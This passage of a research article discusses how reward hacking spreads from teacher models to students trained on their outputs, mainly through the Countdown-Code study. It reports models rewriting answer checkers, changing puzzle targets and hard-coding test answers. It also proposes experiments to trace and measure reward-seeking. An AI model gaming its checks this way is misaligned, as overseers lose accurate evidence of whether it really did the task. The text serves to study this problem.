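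Cloud and colleagues warn that a model that hacks its rewards might pass this tendency on to models trained on its reasoning, even if that reasoning looks harmless. Such teachers may continue to appear, since Anthropic said in a 2026 statement that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a teacher that cheated without anyone arranging it for the experiment. In their task, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 23, for example, 3 × 5 + 8 is correct. The model works with two files, one containing the puzzle and the other a program that checks the answer. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the checker so that any answer passes.

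The teacher, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, attempted about 16,000 puzzles and sometimes tampered with the checker when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept all the attempts that passed the check, as developers commonly do. Roughly 190 of these 15,599 attempts (about 1.2%) had passed by cheating. Students learned to imitate the kept attempts, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for passing the check.

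Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then trained the models that stayed honest to imitate o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. The students hardly cheated after imitation alone, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak. Some smaller models cheated much less, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did. When the researchers removed the few cheating attempts from the data Qwen2.5-7B imitated and repeated everything else, it almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

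A simplified calculation shows how so few examples can matter. Suppose a student solves half its puzzles when it tries honestly, and cheating always passes the check. At first it cheats in 1% of attempts, and in each round it trains only on the attempts that pass, honest or not. Because a cheating attempt is twice as likely to pass as an honest one, the odds of cheating double each round. The student cheats in 56% of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten. If it had never cheated, this training would have had no cheating to reinforce.

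On this account, imitation taught the student how to cheat, and the student's own reward turned this into a strong disposition. The students also cheated in the same way as their teacher. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checker, as o4-mini sometimes did. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat by reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target number to one it could reach. The two models differ in size, so imitation may not be the only reason they cheated differently.

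After reinforcement learning, the tendency to cheat spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, which contains ordinary programming problems, a language-model judge flagged cheating in 38% of the Qwen2.5-7B solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3% before any of this training. Most of the flagged solutions hard-coded the expected answers to those tests rather than rewriting the checker. Switching to a new trick that earns the same kind of reward is closer to goal pursuit than repeating a habit is. But the students themselves had been rewarded for passing checks, so they may not have inherited this from o4-mini.

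Khalifa and colleagues also don't trace o4-mini's cheating to any stage of its training, so it might not have come from reinforcement learning. The student's training data showed the cheating openly, so the student learned it by ordinary imitation, not subliminal learning.

### A teacher whose cheating came from its own reward

Qwen2.5-3B would make a better teacher for this question. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, it cheated in about 60% of attempts after direct reinforcement learning, though no one had shown it how. An experimenter could have this teacher write honest solutions or text unrelated to puzzles, then train a fresh copy of the original model on that text. As a control, another copy would learn from a version of the teacher that had been penalized for tampering during reinforcement learning. The experimenter would test both students before giving them any reward. If the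 cheating teacher's student cheated more often, it would have inherited a disposition that arose from ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes four other models that could serve as teachers. They learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks, after the researchers gave them knowledge of the possible tricks. Instructions not to cheat delayed and reduced the behaviour but didn't prevent it. The researchers then tested whether the strategies spread from two of these models to other agents in the same system, but they did not distil the models into students.

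Counting how often a student cheats would still not show whether it had inherited a particular trick or a tendency to seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) proposes a method that could help distinguish the two. An experimenter could lead one copy of the student to believe that its grader rewards short programs, and another copy to believe that it rewards long ones. A student that sought reward would write shorter programs in the first case and longer ones in the second, while a student that had inherited only the trick of rewriting the checker would have no reason to change the length of its programs. The same test on the teacher would show whether it also adjusted its programs to the grader.
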